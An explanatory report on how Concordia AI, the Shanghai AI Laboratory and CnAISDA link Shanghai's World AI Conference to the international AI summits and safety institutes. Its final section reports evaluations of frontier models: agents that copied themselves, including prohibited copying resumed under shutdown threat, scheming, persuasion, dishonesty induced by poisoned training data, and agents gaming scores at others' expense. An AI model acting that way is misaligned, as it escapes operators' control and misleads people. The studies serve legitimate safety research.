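# How Concordia AI and other Chinese AI safety groups link Shanghai's World AI Conference to the international AI summits

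## The World AI Conference, the AI summits and the network of safety institutes

Governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence in several forums that only partly overlap. Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. The World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July, is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. Between these gatherings, testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union compare methods through an international network of AI safety institutes. China runs WAIC and takes part in the summits but does not belong to the network.

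Three Chinese bodies do much of the work of carrying findings and proposals between the World AI Conference and the international AI summits: Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety; the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory; and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of institutions that debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. What they can achieve depends a good deal on the venues, all of which have changed since 2023.

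### From trade fair to diplomatic venue

The 2026 conference was the ninth, and much of it was still a trade fair. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports more than 1,100 companies and intended purchases of about 20.36 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, walked the expo hall and found most visitors looking at humanoid robots. The leaders spoke in a separate building across the street, she wrote in *Forum*, a set of expert commentaries from Stanford's DigiChina project.

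More senior politicians now speak at the World AI Conference (WAIC). Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, spoke in 2024 and 2025. Nobody of his rank had come before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 conference. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time, as Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, and gave the keynote. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke. The speakers listed in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) include no Western head of government.

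The Shanghai government, which hosted the four-day event, reported that it drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations and 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers and 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal. The figure of 102 combines countries and organisations, so it does not show how many governments sent representatives.

The significance of a speech at WAIC depends on the forum where it is given. The main forum is in effect a continuation of the opening ceremony and has the backing of several ministries. Below it are the plenaries. In 2025 there were two, one on the frontiers of science and one on development and safety. CnAISDA organised the session on development and safety, which was the first flagship session in WAIC's history explicitly about safety. Many kinds of institutions, including Concordia AI, host the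 smaller forums, of which there were more than 100 in 2025 and nearly 160 in 2026. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, fewer than one in six and only one more than the year before.

Speakers debate the details in the smaller forums. At those Sacks attended in 2026, they discussed whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) should bear legal liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry an identity number from production to disposal. The main forum matters more as a signal. In 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo that April, warned there that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. He had not spoken publicly on such risks before.

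Xi's own speech went in the same direction a year later. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, said it contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, meaning the risk that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. She did not take this as proof that China's leaders share the worries of safety researchers abroad. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, stretched "human control" to cover preserving human judgment and power in general. This much looser idea would not necessarily lead anyone to fund technical safety research.

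### The 2025 Action Plan

The 2025 WAIC also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation on innovation, infrastructure, sustainability and safety. According to Concordia AI's summary, the safety proposals include risk assessment and emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, more spending on research into how models work internally, and ways to trace misuse.

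The proposal that matters for the safety institutes is to build shared platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety tests. A developer whose model had passed a test in one country would then not need to repeat it in another. This requires both countries to measure the same thing in comparable ways and to trust each other to report the results honestly. China and the United States currently meet neither condition.

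Concordia AI also had doubts about the plan because it came out under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and no ministry publicly took responsibility for carrying it out. The 2026 documents only partly address this. The conference's closing text, which the news site Jiemian printed in full as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, has 15 points. They include guardrails for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), global crisis mechanisms and mutual recognition of standards, but not shared platforms for safety tests. A separate cooperation plan does have the backing of government departments, led by China's economic planning agency, but the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a programme mostly about data, computing power, open-source software and applications. Security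 governance is one of its eight areas.

The idea of pooled testing has also come up outside the network of safety institutes. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, invited organisations worldwide to share evaluation capacity and benchmarks. It made the invitation in Geneva in July 2026, at a summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. China is a full member of that agency but not of the institute network.

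### WAICO

Li Qiang proposed a new international body in his 2025 speech. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement founding it, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 of the 37 signatories under Asia (including Russia), 13 under Africa, five under Latin America and the Caribbean, and three under Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia).

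Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the treaty article by article. The treaty gives WAICO a Secretariat and a Council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. WAICO's remit is civilian, and addressing AI risks is one of its four purposes, alongside developing AI for everyone, widening cooperation and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. Its functions include training, matching countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, and aligning national rules and technical standards, but none involves testing models. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that with three members, two would make a quorum and the organisation would amount to a bilateral arrangement.

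What is WAICO for? Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, a grouping of governments tied to the OECD. On her reading China is betting that countries priced out of the best American models, and tired of following rules they had no part in writing, will prefer an alternative in Shanghai. She thinks the offer is better than most of China's earlier attempts at this, but wants to see a broader range of signatories before she believes in it. (Her example is a little awkward. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired the Global Partnership's council meeting in February 2026, as the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026) shows.)

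China's account gives the United Nations a central role. The Chair's Statement supports the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and presents WAICO as open to every country and bound to the principles of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. However, WAICO is not a UN body, and Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business outlet, describes it as operating outside the UN system.

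Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, suggests in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO may serve China by building a standing group of states that back its positions at the UN. For now, she sees it mainly as a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it more of an optics exercise, with no Western and few African countries taking part. They were wrong about Africa, since ten of the 29 founders are African. They were right that Western states are absent, but signing up does not seem to commit a country to one camp. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, a few weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement, and Kenya belongs to both WAICO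 and the network of safety institutes.

### The AI summits

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, had a narrower subject, the safety of frontier AI. China signed its closing declaration alongside the United States and the European Union. In Seoul in May 2024, Chinese officials joined the ministers' session, but China did not sign the ministerial statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments for developers. China signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

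China has signed three of the four main texts, but these signatures committed it to little. The New Delhi declaration had 91 endorsements within days, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It contained voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* noted. The head of the American delegation could sign it and still declare, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

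The label "Western" fits the summit series only loosely, though commentators often use it to contrast the series with WAIC. Two of the four hosts were Asian, and one of them, India, was the first developing country to host. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month before WAIC's usual dates. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Switzerland wants to use it to press for the participation of developing countries. Chinese officials emphasise the same goal in Shanghai.

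### The safety institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI for serious risks. The British and American institutes are set up to test frontier models independently of the companies that build them, and they get access to the models through agreements with those companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) did not find this testing function at CnAISDA. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to evaluate their models before release.

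The institutes formed their international network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from its name, changing it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of name to evolving priorities and says the members would concentrate on how to measure what AI systems can do.

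NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its participation aims at practices that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Britain's announcement has no such language. It is hard to see how China could join while a founding member describes the purpose in those terms.

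The network's output is technical and would be useful to any competent tester. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, read through transcripts to catch faults, and estimate uncertainty. Evaluators should also check performance in different languages, since safeguards that work in one may fail in another. The members had not settled how much to publish when a test method could help someone cause harm, or how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

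A fuller guidance document for outside evaluators followed in July, around a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its contents. One part covers elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. A tester who does this badly will conclude that a model is harmless when it is only poorly prompted. Another part covers the settings and scoring rules that make two evaluations comparable. Mutual recognition would need this groundwork, which the institutes are doing without China. They plan to work on AI agents next, which were also a major topic at the WAIC forums that July.

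As of July 2026, when UK AISI listed the same ten members, the network's membership had not changed since its founding. Neither China nor India is a member, although India hosted a summit at which the network planned to meet. China's absence leaves a larger gap in the network's coverage because Chinese companies now build models close to the frontier, and many people outside China download and use them.

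## Concordia AI's forums, summit appearances and reports on China

No Chinese institution belongs to the institute network, but Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, attended the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety. Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a short biography, also lists him as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Concordia AI is a certified social enterprise in Beijing, roughly a business with a public purpose. It advises on AI policy in China, helps Chinese researchers get started in technical safety work, and promotes international cooperation.

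Concordia AI says it is not funded by or affiliated with any government or political group. It has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Both statements come from a conflict-of-interest slide near the end of *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey by Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024). Zhou, Ng and Tse do not name the companies, but they say the fees were unrelated to the survey.

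A safety group in Beijing has few other ways to pay its staff. Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" (quoted in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, 2026). To fund such a group, a foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or run a temporary project through a Chinese partner, with the money going through the partner's bank account. Since 2023, China's Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

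Concordia AI is close to the government, although it receives no government funding. By 2024 it was deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee.

### Its forums at the World AI Conference

On 5 July 2024, during that year's WAIC, Concordia AI hosted a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. A Shanghai city official opened it and cited the Bletchley Declaration alongside China's own proposals. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, then presented the interim findings of the international scientific report on AI safety that he chairs. Governments had commissioned that report at Bletchley, so his talk brought the summits' work directly to Shanghai.

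The speakers agreed most readily on the limits of existing methods. According to Concordia AI (2024), researchers from Berkeley, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory all thought that current alignment techniques, which try to make a model act as people intend, cannot ensure that models are safe. But they emphasised different dangers. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves, while Dawn Song of Berkeley wanted ways to detect early when an AI agent starts to seek power as a means to another goal.

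The session on testing matters most for mutual recognition. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described their institutions' safety tests. They then joined a panel with Ruimin He, Singapore's chief AI officer, and Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which large American AI developers set up. The panel considered existing tests insufficient and ad hoc. Meserole asked for a shared vocabulary, so that testers everywhere would mean the same thing by a term like "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). He also urged testers to examine whole systems, not only models. The institute network still counted this as an open problem in February 2026. A year after the panel, WAIC's Action Plan proposed mutually recognised tests. There is no evidence that the panel led to the proposal,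 but some of the people who would have to make such a scheme work had already discussed testing with each other.

Opinions differed more on money and institutions. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, proposed that 10% of AI research effort should go to safety, while Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted a central AI office at the UN, similar to the European Union's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that national leaders would agree on much soon. He preferred what he called "safety in parallel", in which experts in China and the United States would first compare practices and a formal agreement might come later.

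Zhang Linghan, a law professor and member of a UN advisory body on AI, questioned whether governments should regulate AI by degree of risk. She said China was pursuing a strategy based on values instead. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts systems by risk.

Concordia AI chose the panels and wrote the account of them, which probably makes the speakers seem to agree more than they did. A bigger weakness is that none of the listed speakers worked for a Chinese AI company at the time, although those companies would have to carry out most of what the speakers recommended. The speakers came from universities, state laboratories, think tanks, governments and foreign industry.

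Concordia AI hosted another forum in 2025 and added a smaller workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It held the workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups (the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab) and two institutes at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Concordia AI reports that participants came from Asia, Europe and the Americas and included people from companies and international organisations. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier to speak frankly, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether participants got as far as discussing, for example, who in Beijing would take a call from Washington about a dangerous model.

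The 2026 event had a new name, the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. The August archive of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists among the speakers Bengio, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen and Tsinghua dean Xue Lan, all of whom had also spoken in 2024. The newcomers included Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. The speakers discussed global governance, AI that improves itself, and open weights, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Open weights are an awkward subject for a Chinese host because China's leading developers release many of their best models this way, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Concordia AI also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models at the same conference.

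Tse noticed a change in the topics discussed at WAIC that year. He told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news outlet, that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and of protecting critical infrastructure from the risks of frontier models.

### At the AI summits

Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations that took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024. Tse spoke in the ministers' session, and Concordia AI published his remarks. He made three proposals:

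- Governments should agree on red lines, by which he meant risks that the international community may find intolerable. He pointed to a list that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing that March. It covered AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people.
- An international network should keep testing for early signs that a model is approaching one of these lines, and should cover every main centre of frontier AI development.
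- Countries should work out in advance how to respond when a model crosses a threshold. They could require more safety research and human oversight until the developer has proved the system safe.

The 2025 workshop in Shanghai took up the second and third of these. The institute network that governments formed six months after Seoul is narrower than the one Tse described because it leaves China out. Tse had tried to prevent this by telling the ministers that one major Chinese think tank with government ties and two state-funded laboratories were already testing for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). But in 2024 no single Chinese body presented itself as the country's safety institute, so it was not obvious whom the other governments should have invited.

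Concordia AI also took part in the Paris summit, according to its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees the group's international projects, does much of the work between summits. She manages Concordia AI's dealings with the United Nations, the AI summits and unofficial dialogues between experts, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

### Writing and talking with Western experts

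Ng was in the writing group for the interim scientific report that Bengio presented in Shanghai. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also lists her as a contributor, along with people from Oxford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. The UK AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat. A researcher from Beijing can therefore help write an AI risk assessment that the institute supports, although Chinese testers are not represented in the network it coordinates.

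Tse and Ng also took part in the April 2025 Singapore Conference on AI, which produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety written by experts from China, the United States and elsewhere. Tse sits on the steering committee for the conference's 2026 edition. Research priorities and summaries of evidence are easier to agree on than a treaty because they do not bind the writers' governments, which is also why neither text could settle a question like mutual recognition.

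In the autumn of 2026 a Concordia AI delegation visited the United States. Politico first reported the trip, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised the story. In October the delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and attended events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

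According to Ng, the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks. Concordia AI can help answer the second question, which is the subject of its reports. Ng and Tse can pass on what people in Beijing think about the first, but they cannot speak for the Chinese government or for any company that would have to slow down.

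The political setting was poor. The United States and nine allies had just signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China when the story appeared, and the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

### The State of AI Safety in China

Concordia AI timed the first two editions of its best-known publication, the survey *The State of AI Safety in China*, close to international summits and the next two close to WAIC. The first came out in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, where Tse shared it with other attendees. The second followed on 14 May 2024, a week before Seoul. The third, covering May 2024 to June 2025, appeared at WAIC, and the fourth came out on 14 July 2026, days before that year's conference.

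The report's readers are largely foreign. After the first edition, Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. The 2024 edition has 107 slides on technical research, Chinese and international policy, company practices, expert views and public opinion. Zhou, Ng and Tse took their scope from the Bletchley summit, covering highly capable general-purpose models and narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. They left out autonomous weapons.

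Concordia AI also counted papers and preprints on the safety of frontier models, mainly large general models or AI for scientific research. It included only those with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and sorted them by subject, such as alignment, resistance to attack, and the evaluation of dangerous abilities. To find the leading research groups, it looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since these authors usually guide the work. It listed a group if one of the group's researchers was among those names on at least three papers.

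| Period | Papers on frontier AI safety | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to late 2023 | 6 a month | Average |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 a month | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

EconoTimes reported the last two figures, which come from the July 2026 edition. That edition also identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, up from 11 groups two years earlier. The Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to roughly one paper in ten.

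A nearly fourfold rise in two years is large enough that it probably reflects real growth in interest, even though the table compares averages with single months and output varies with conference deadlines. But the figures do not show whether safety takes up a larger share of Chinese AI research, which has itself grown quickly. They also do not show where the work happened. The 2024 edition counted ByteDance as a key group although researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. The rules also leave out some Chinese safety research, such as studies of how small models work internally.

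The survey also gives good evidence that more papers do not make a company's products safer. In the same months that the count more than doubled, Zhou, Ng and Tse found that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published little sign of testing their models for the more extreme risks. DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model named alignment with human values as a goal but reported no safety benchmark. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, said that nearly 20% of its large-model technical team worked on ethics, a claim Zhou, Ng and Tse called difficult to verify. This picture is more guarded than the one in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Ng and Tse. The podcast's introduction describes AI safety in China as "much more advanced" than people generally appreciate.

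### What a group in Beijing can publish

Published doubts are more about the conditions Concordia AI works under than about the group itself. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It also argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

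This is easy to miss because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. Zhou, Ng and Tse illustrate the ambiguity with China's first national standard on the security of generative AI, from February 2024. The standard mentions deception and self-replication but contains no concrete measures against them, while it requires developers to check the content of at least 4,000 training data samples, 96% of which must comply. Zhou, Ng and Tse pass no judgement on the political censorship that content rules in China involve. Leaving out censorship and weapons is defensible in a survey of frontier risks, but it is also convenient for a group that has to keep working in Beijing.

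Within those limits Concordia AI can be quite critical. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an American podcaster's account of a visit, points out that the group publishes safety scores for 47 frontier models in Chinese and English "without apparent difficulty", although OpenAI and Anthropic score higher than the Chinese developers. That is decent evidence that the authorities tolerate criticism of Chinese companies' models, though criticism of the government's own conduct would be a much harder test. *Chinese AI*, the same podcast's long interview with Tse, concedes in its introduction that friendly conversations cannot rule out a hidden agenda on the Chinese side. Readers can use the surveys without settling that question, because Concordia AI publishes its database of papers and its counting rules for anyone to check.

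### How Tse compares WAIC with the summits

Tse told WIRED in 2025 that a visitor could have attended AI safety events nonstop during WAIC week, unlike at some other AI summits.

Concordia AI's figures support the first half of Tse's description. The 16 safety forums it counted that year took place over three days, or about five a day. In the four days before the opening, leading Chinese and Western scientists had also met in Shanghai to draft a statement on AI safety, which Tse signed, and the crisis workshop took place on the sidelines, so nobody could have attended everything. The number of safety forums had barely risen since 2024, so Tse was describing a regular feature of WAIC rather than a surge of interest. Most forums were about other subjects, and a visitor who came for robots could easily have missed AI safety.

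The comparison with the summits is harder to judge. It cannot apply to Bletchley, where the whole agenda was the safety of frontier AI, but it fits Paris better because that summit covered a much wider range of subjects. Tse also has a stake in the comparison as the host of one of the 16 forums.

Counting events also gives a panel of professors the same weight as a meeting of governments. WAIC 2025 had a meeting of governments too, with ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations. By Concordia AI's account, they seem to have talked mainly about closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Safety was on the agenda, but the official summary did not emphasise it.

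## The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and the tests built on it

WAIC 2025 produced a risk framework for frontier AI and a long set of accompanying test results. Both came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI. Unlike Concordia AI, the laboratory has state backing and trains its own models. It belongs to CnAISDA and organised one of the conference's two plenaries with a Shanghai district government.

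Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and chief scientist, announced SafeWork, the programme that includes the framework, in his keynote there. Concordia AI described the other projects in its newsletter. V1 explores formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for code that AI agents write. T1 is a platform for training safe reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and R1 is one such model.

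### The 45-degree law

With SafeWork, the laboratory is trying to put into practice the "45-degree law", which Zhou first presented at WAIC 2024. The law is that AI models' safety should improve at the same rate as their capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, a developer who does this moves along a 45-degree line, and one who makes models stronger without making them safer falls below it.

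This is really a recommendation, since nothing forces safety to keep up with capability. Capability and safety also have no common unit, so the angle depends on how someone draws the axes, and a developer could stay on the line by choosing easy safety tests. Zhou has since proposed a five-level scale of AI ability with matching safety standards. At the fourth level, a system exceeds 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou thinks it would need an evolving capacity to reflect on itself.

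The 45-degree law is at least known in government. At the 2025 plenary on development and safety, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at China's economic planning agency, singled it out as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

### From risks to zones

In 2024 Zhou also suggested yellow warning lines and red lines for AI, and the framework is a procedure for using them. Version 1.0 came out at WAIC 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains how the original framework works and adapts its six stages to open-weight models.

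Under the framework, the developer first identifies risks in four categories: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks such as AI agents colluding with each other.

The second stage sets the thresholds. A red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, which comes from working out a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. Each scenario has three parts:

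- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and who supervises it
- the threat source, meaning who or what causes the harm (this can be the model itself)
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen

In the third stage the developer tests whether the model has crossed a yellow line, and in the fourth it sorts the model into a green, yellow or red zone. A green model can go into routine use with continued monitoring. A yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red one, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

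The fifth stage is mitigation. For yellow-zone models, version 2.0 relies on checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use it. The developer repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable. The last stage, governance, covers the developer's risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility.

### Self-replication as an example

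Self-replication is a good example of how the stages fit together because the laboratory has tested it in more than one way. An agent replicates itself if it sets up a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision. The outcome to avoid is an agent that spreads until people can no longer shut it down. In the laboratory's scenario, the deployment environment is a cluster of servers that the agent has permission to manage, and the threat source is the agent itself. The enabling capability is noticing a reason to make copies, planning the steps and carrying them out.

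In its first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested whether agents assigned to keep a busy service running would launch copies of themselves without being told to. Most models stayed in the green zone. Reasoning models generally copied themselves less, but some landed in the yellow zone. A threat of shutdown led some models to resume copying that the rules prohibited. The framework would require developers to add safeguards to the yellow-zone models and control how customers could use them.

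The February 2026 update of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added a harder test. Liu and colleagues told agents to keep a service available while an automated process kept shrinking it. The lasting solution was to set up a separate copy that the process would not touch. They tested the 18 models from the first report, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 21 set-ups. In 18 of these, the model launched at least one extra copy in some runs, but in only seven did it ever set up the separate copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning did best, succeeding in 70% of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 20% of runs and launched far too many copies in 80%.

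Liu and colleagues describe behaviour like this as survival-driven, which seems too strong. The agents had orders to keep the service available, and making a copy was a sensible way to obey. The copies also stayed inside the same cluster. The test does show that many models could take the technical steps and that some overshot badly, which would already be a problem in an agent with real permissions.

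### How it compares with company frameworks

Most of this resembles the safety frameworks of Western AI companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, most of them American. Most of these policies define dangerous levels of capability and check test results against them. Anthropic pairs its thresholds with the safeguards they require, much as a yellow line does. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes, which is closer to a red line.

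The Shanghai framework covers slightly different risks from most company frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most company frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and several developers added manipulation in 2025. The Shanghai framework covered manipulation and collusion between agents from its first version.

The companies do poorly at stating how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every provider less than 25% for this, because their thresholds often use words like "severe" with no measurable condition. The open-weight version by Tse and colleagues uses similar labels for its zones, which are "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable". Version 2.0 does specify red lines for each field, but somebody still has to judge when a scenario has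 become realistic.

A more important difference is that a company framework is a developer's promise about what it will do with its own models, so outsiders can hold the company to it, while the laboratory and Concordia AI wrote guidelines for developers in general. If their tests put a company's model in the red zone, the framework would not oblige the company to stop.

The Chinese developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, has moved closer to a commitment. It wrote the open-weight version of the framework with Concordia AI in November 2026. In August, it had announced a staged release of its GLM-5.3 model, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners tried the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

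The open-weight version also fixes a serious gap in the safeguards for yellow-zone models, which assume that the developer controls access. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, and to treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability. They say yellow-zone models should have a restricted or staged release. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open weights increase that risk.

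### What the laboratory found

For the July 2025 report, the laboratory tested eight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and ten from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and none of them crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, certain reasoning models yellow |
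| Strategic deception and scheming | Mostly green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion | No zone |

In the persuasion tests, most of the 18 models were good enough at changing opinions to fall in the yellow zone, which calls for controlled deployment. But only five of the 18 were proprietary, so several of the yellow-zone models must already have been free to download, making their deployment hard to control.

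The laboratory was more cautious about biology and chemistry. It had tested whether models could find errors in laboratory procedures, what they knew about hazardous substances and whether they refused to share that knowledge. A high score on such tests does not show that a model could guide someone through a whole attack, and the laboratory said it would need detailed threat modelling to draw stronger conclusions. It did not assign collusion to a risk zone because the danger depends on more than what a single model can do.

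Newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, the opposite of the trend required under the 45-degree law.

The February 2026 update, version 1.5, adds 13 models, eight of them Chinese and five American, and revises five of the seven areas. It leaves biological and chemical risks and collusion as they were. Liu and colleagues found that:

- Recent reasoning models were much better at persuasion than the previous generation. A new training method reduced the resulting shifts in opinion by up to 62%.
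- Flawed examples making up only 1% to 5% of the training data were enough to make a model dishonest on other subjects.
- Agents that learned from their own past work picked up shortcuts that earned good scores at other people's expense. They also reused unsafe tools that they had made themselves. Safety reminders in the prompt helped only superficially.

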